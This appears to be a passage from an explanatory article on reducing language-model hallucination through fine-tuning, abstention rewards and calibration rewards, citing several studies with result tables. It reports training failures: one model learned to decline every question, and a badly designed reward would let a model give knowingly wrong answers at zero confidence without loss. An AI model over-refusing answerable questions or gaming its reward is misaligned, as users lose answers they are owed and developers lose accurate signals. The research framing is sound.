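K is the share of the training set that is known examples the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model that learns all the known examples and none of the unknown ones reaches an accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown ones as well lowers accuracy to 36.4%, slightly below its starting point. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set, but by less.

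### Learning to guess

One proposed explanation is that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen. If a training question is about something the model has never learned, nothing in the question helps it predict the answer, but it can still lower its training penalty by producing the mix of answers typical of such questions. It then gives the same "blind guess" when users ask unfamiliar questions.

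To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B half the time and C the other half. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C. When the training set used all four letters equally, the probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter.

Like the chemist's birthday, a blind guess is confident in wording but not in probability, so asking again would still expose the error.

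The same experiment suggests a remedy, provided the training labels match what the model knows. The researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions in the training set with "I don't know", and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

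### Overwriting similar facts

Guessing may not explain why a model fails questions it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with smaller open-weight models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. Without unknown facts in the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

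They then trained a model on invented facts about which countries made-up places are in. Some places had names combined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds teach the model to answer questions about places it has never encountered, so if learned guessing caused the damage, both should cause about as much. With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4.

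Names that were partly realistic had effects in between. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more like real ones. The researchers explain this with a model of memory in which each new fact also shifts the answers to other questions:

shift in an old answer = strength of the update × similarity between the new subject and the old one

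Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes a model more likely to answer "Greece" when asked where Milan is, because the network represents the two names similarly. This resembles overshadowing, except that newly learned facts displace older ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts.

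One weakness of the test against the guessing explanation is that a model can easily tell a random code from a place name, so it could learn to guess about codes without changing how it treats real places. Guessing also explains errors on questions the model could never answer, while overwriting explains errors on questions it could answer before. Both could happen in the same training run.

Overwriting is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. Accuracy on known facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well as before. If the aim is only to teach a style of answering, a developer can instead update just the model's attention layers. With this method, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on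 the known ones.

Adding facts by fine-tuning is therefore less dangerous than the 2024 results suggested, at least for short facts and models with up to 8 billion weights. But the developer still needs to have the facts, and has to train the model again when they change.

### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without anyone labelling the unfamiliar questions first. The developer sets a reward for each outcome, and the best response depends on the model's chance of being right.

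Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. On a question with four options, a blind guess then earns an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining if abstaining also loses 3 points, but worse if abstaining scores 0. On unfamiliar questions, the trained models guessed under the first rule and mostly abstained under the second.

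Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining, r, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, or 2p − 1. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only if:

p > (1 + r)/2

Two small models were trained on medical exam questions with four options, plus "I don't know". The table shows the share of questions that each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.

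| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if p is above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

With a reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the success rate of a random guess, so it makes sense that neither model ever declined. Training with a reward of 0.3 cut Qwen's errors from 27.3% to 10.3%, but it also cut right answers from 65.4% to 48.0%. With a reward of 0, Qwen made about as many errors as before training and gave fewer right answers. Each test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

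Granite's collapse shows how fragile this kind of training can be. When the reward for declining is 0.3, declining every question earns 0.30 points on average. The more selective behaviour Granite learned when declining earned 0 would have earned about 0.32, so the reward barely favoured preserving its right answers. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar failure with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in which abstention rises early in training and the model never recovers.

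Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics questions. It almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and it still declined no questions afterwards. Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the questions, but it got only 35% right, compared with 66% when trained with rewards alone.

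Larger tests had better results. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved passages. It compared this with training that rewarded wrong answers and abstentions equally. The table shows the average shares of questions that the models answered correctly and incorrectly. They declined to answer the rest.

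| Model | Before training: right / wrong | Same reward for errors and abstentions: right / wrong | Abstentions rewarded above errors: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no passages | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with passages | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no passages | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
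| Qwen2.5 7B, with passages | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |

Without passages, Llama made less than half as many errors after training, and its accuracy fell by only about one point. Its accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with training that ignored abstention. Even so, about 40% of the answers it gave were wrong, which is consistent with the rewards, since they make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

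### Letting the user set the threshold

Fixed rewards train a model to use one threshold, but different uses need different thresholds. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow a confidence target, t, stated in the prompt. The rewards followed the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed, so the model lost t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

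An earlier attempt at this had failed, and the researchers traced the failure to the training algorithm. It samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. The rewards are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, or −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9, but both pairs become −1 and +1, so the model gets the same signal whatever the target. Leaving out the division fixed this, although the researchers also had to scale down the largest penalties to keep training stable.

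After the fix, raising the target from 10% to 90% made a model with 4 billion weights decline 49% of questions instead of 19%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

The method worked much better for mathematics than for obscure facts. On competition mathematics problems, ordinary training left a model with 30 billion weights an average of 22 percentage points short of its targets, and the new training closed the gap. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified, the average shortfall stayed at about 37 points. The published figures imply that only about 9% of the model's answers to these questions were right after the new training, almost the same as with ordinary training. The model declined more of the questions, but was hardly better at choosing which ones to decline.

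One likely reason is that the training questions covered mathematics and HotpotQA, not obscure facts. The model also got only about 8% of the answers right when it had to answer every question.

### Rewards for accurate percentages

Instead of making the model decline, a developer can train it to give an answer with a percentage and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

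reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the reported confidence. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to:

p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by reporting q = p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while reporting 90% gives −0.27. When q = p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

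The reward needs both the point for a right answer and the squared penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could give an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest guess at 30% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. A logarithmic penalty would cause the same problem even with the point for a right answer, because the honest guess would then earn about −0.31 on average, instead of 0 for the obviously wrong answer.

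The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA with some of the relevant passages removed and, separately, on mathematics. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Reward | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
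| Six other question sets | Accuracy only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other question sets | With squared penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Accuracy only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | With squared penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The penalty reduced accuracy by less than one point on the tasks used for training and greatly improved calibration. Outside HotpotQA, the calibration error was still 0.21, so a reported confidence of 80% could be far from the actual accuracy. The gain in discrimination is also less impressive than it looks, because on HotpotQA the average token probability of the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than that of the trained model's percentages.

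Accuracy can fall further if developers add a supervised stage first. A version of the mathematics model that began with 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that stage.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident, the changes to its weights that improve accuracy fastest conflict with those that improve calibration fastest. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' result, which concerns the best possible outcome rather than the path training takes towards it.

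### What models learn about their own accuracy

A model that reports well-calibrated confidence percentages might have learned to detect its errors, or only to detect when its answers vary. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, distinguished between these possibilities by training ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

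They measured accuracy as the probability the model assigned to the right option. For consistency, they converted the entropy of the model's probabilities into a score from 0 to 1, as Bouchard and Chauhan do with semantic entropy.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

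Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73, but the result depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. For models trained on most kinds of arithmetic and tested on easy multiplication, confidence correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99 for Qwen3.5 9B).

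On medical topics missing from its training set, the same model's confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and only 0.81 with accuracy. It was highly confident on questions it consistently got right, and also on many where it consistently chose the same wrong option. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine.

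Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn to detect how settled their own answer is, an ability that works on any subject. They suggest that the models also learn how well they do on particular kinds of question, but that this knowledge doesn't carry over to new subjects.

This result is discouraging for consistent errors. A model trained this way on medicine would probably report high confidence that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon. Training it on similar misconceptions might help, but someone would first have to find those misconceptions and label the answers. The result also suggests that correctness probes that do well on misconceptions may do so only because their training and test questions are alike.

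The study covers small models that chose from fixed options without reasoning first, so larger models might do better. Consistency is still useful on new subjects because consistent answers are usually right.

### Whether the two are rivals

Training a model to abstain often begins with measuring which facts it can already recall. Gekhman and colleagues did this by sampling 170 answers per question, then changed the labels of unknown facts to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%, but right answers also fell, from 43.0% to 36.3%.

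This sampling differs slightly from uncertainty quantification because it compares the answers with a known correct one. That gives training an advantage, since a consistent error in the training set gets the label "I don't know" even though its semantic entropy is zero. It is difficult to make the model generalize this response to consistent errors outside the training set.

Measuring uncertainty carefully doesn't guarantee the best training method, either. Wei and colleagues also tried labelling a question "I don't know" if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. After training on these labels, Llama got 19.9% of questions right and 33.5% wrong without passages, worse on both counts than after training with rewards.

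Fine-tuning takes extra computation once, before the model is deployed, while semantic entropy needs about ten extra answers for every question a user asks. Sampling 256 answers to each of 10,000 training questions takes as many answers as checking 256,000 users' questions with semantic entropy. After that, the fine-tuned model can abstain without generating extra answers. A busy service would soon use less computation with fine-tuning, although this comparison leaves out the training itself.

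Measuring uncertainty is the only option for a developer who can't change the model's weights. It is also useful after fine-tuning, because the labels reflect which questions one model could answer when they were made. If a developer later adds the chemist's birthday, a model trained to decline that question may keep declining it.

The methods also work together. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers from their trained model and weighted each answer's vote by its reported confidence, which gave more right answers than a plain majority vote. But if every sample contains the same error, no weighting can change the result. A developer who knows about the error can train the model on the correct fact, but finding the error requires a source outside the model.
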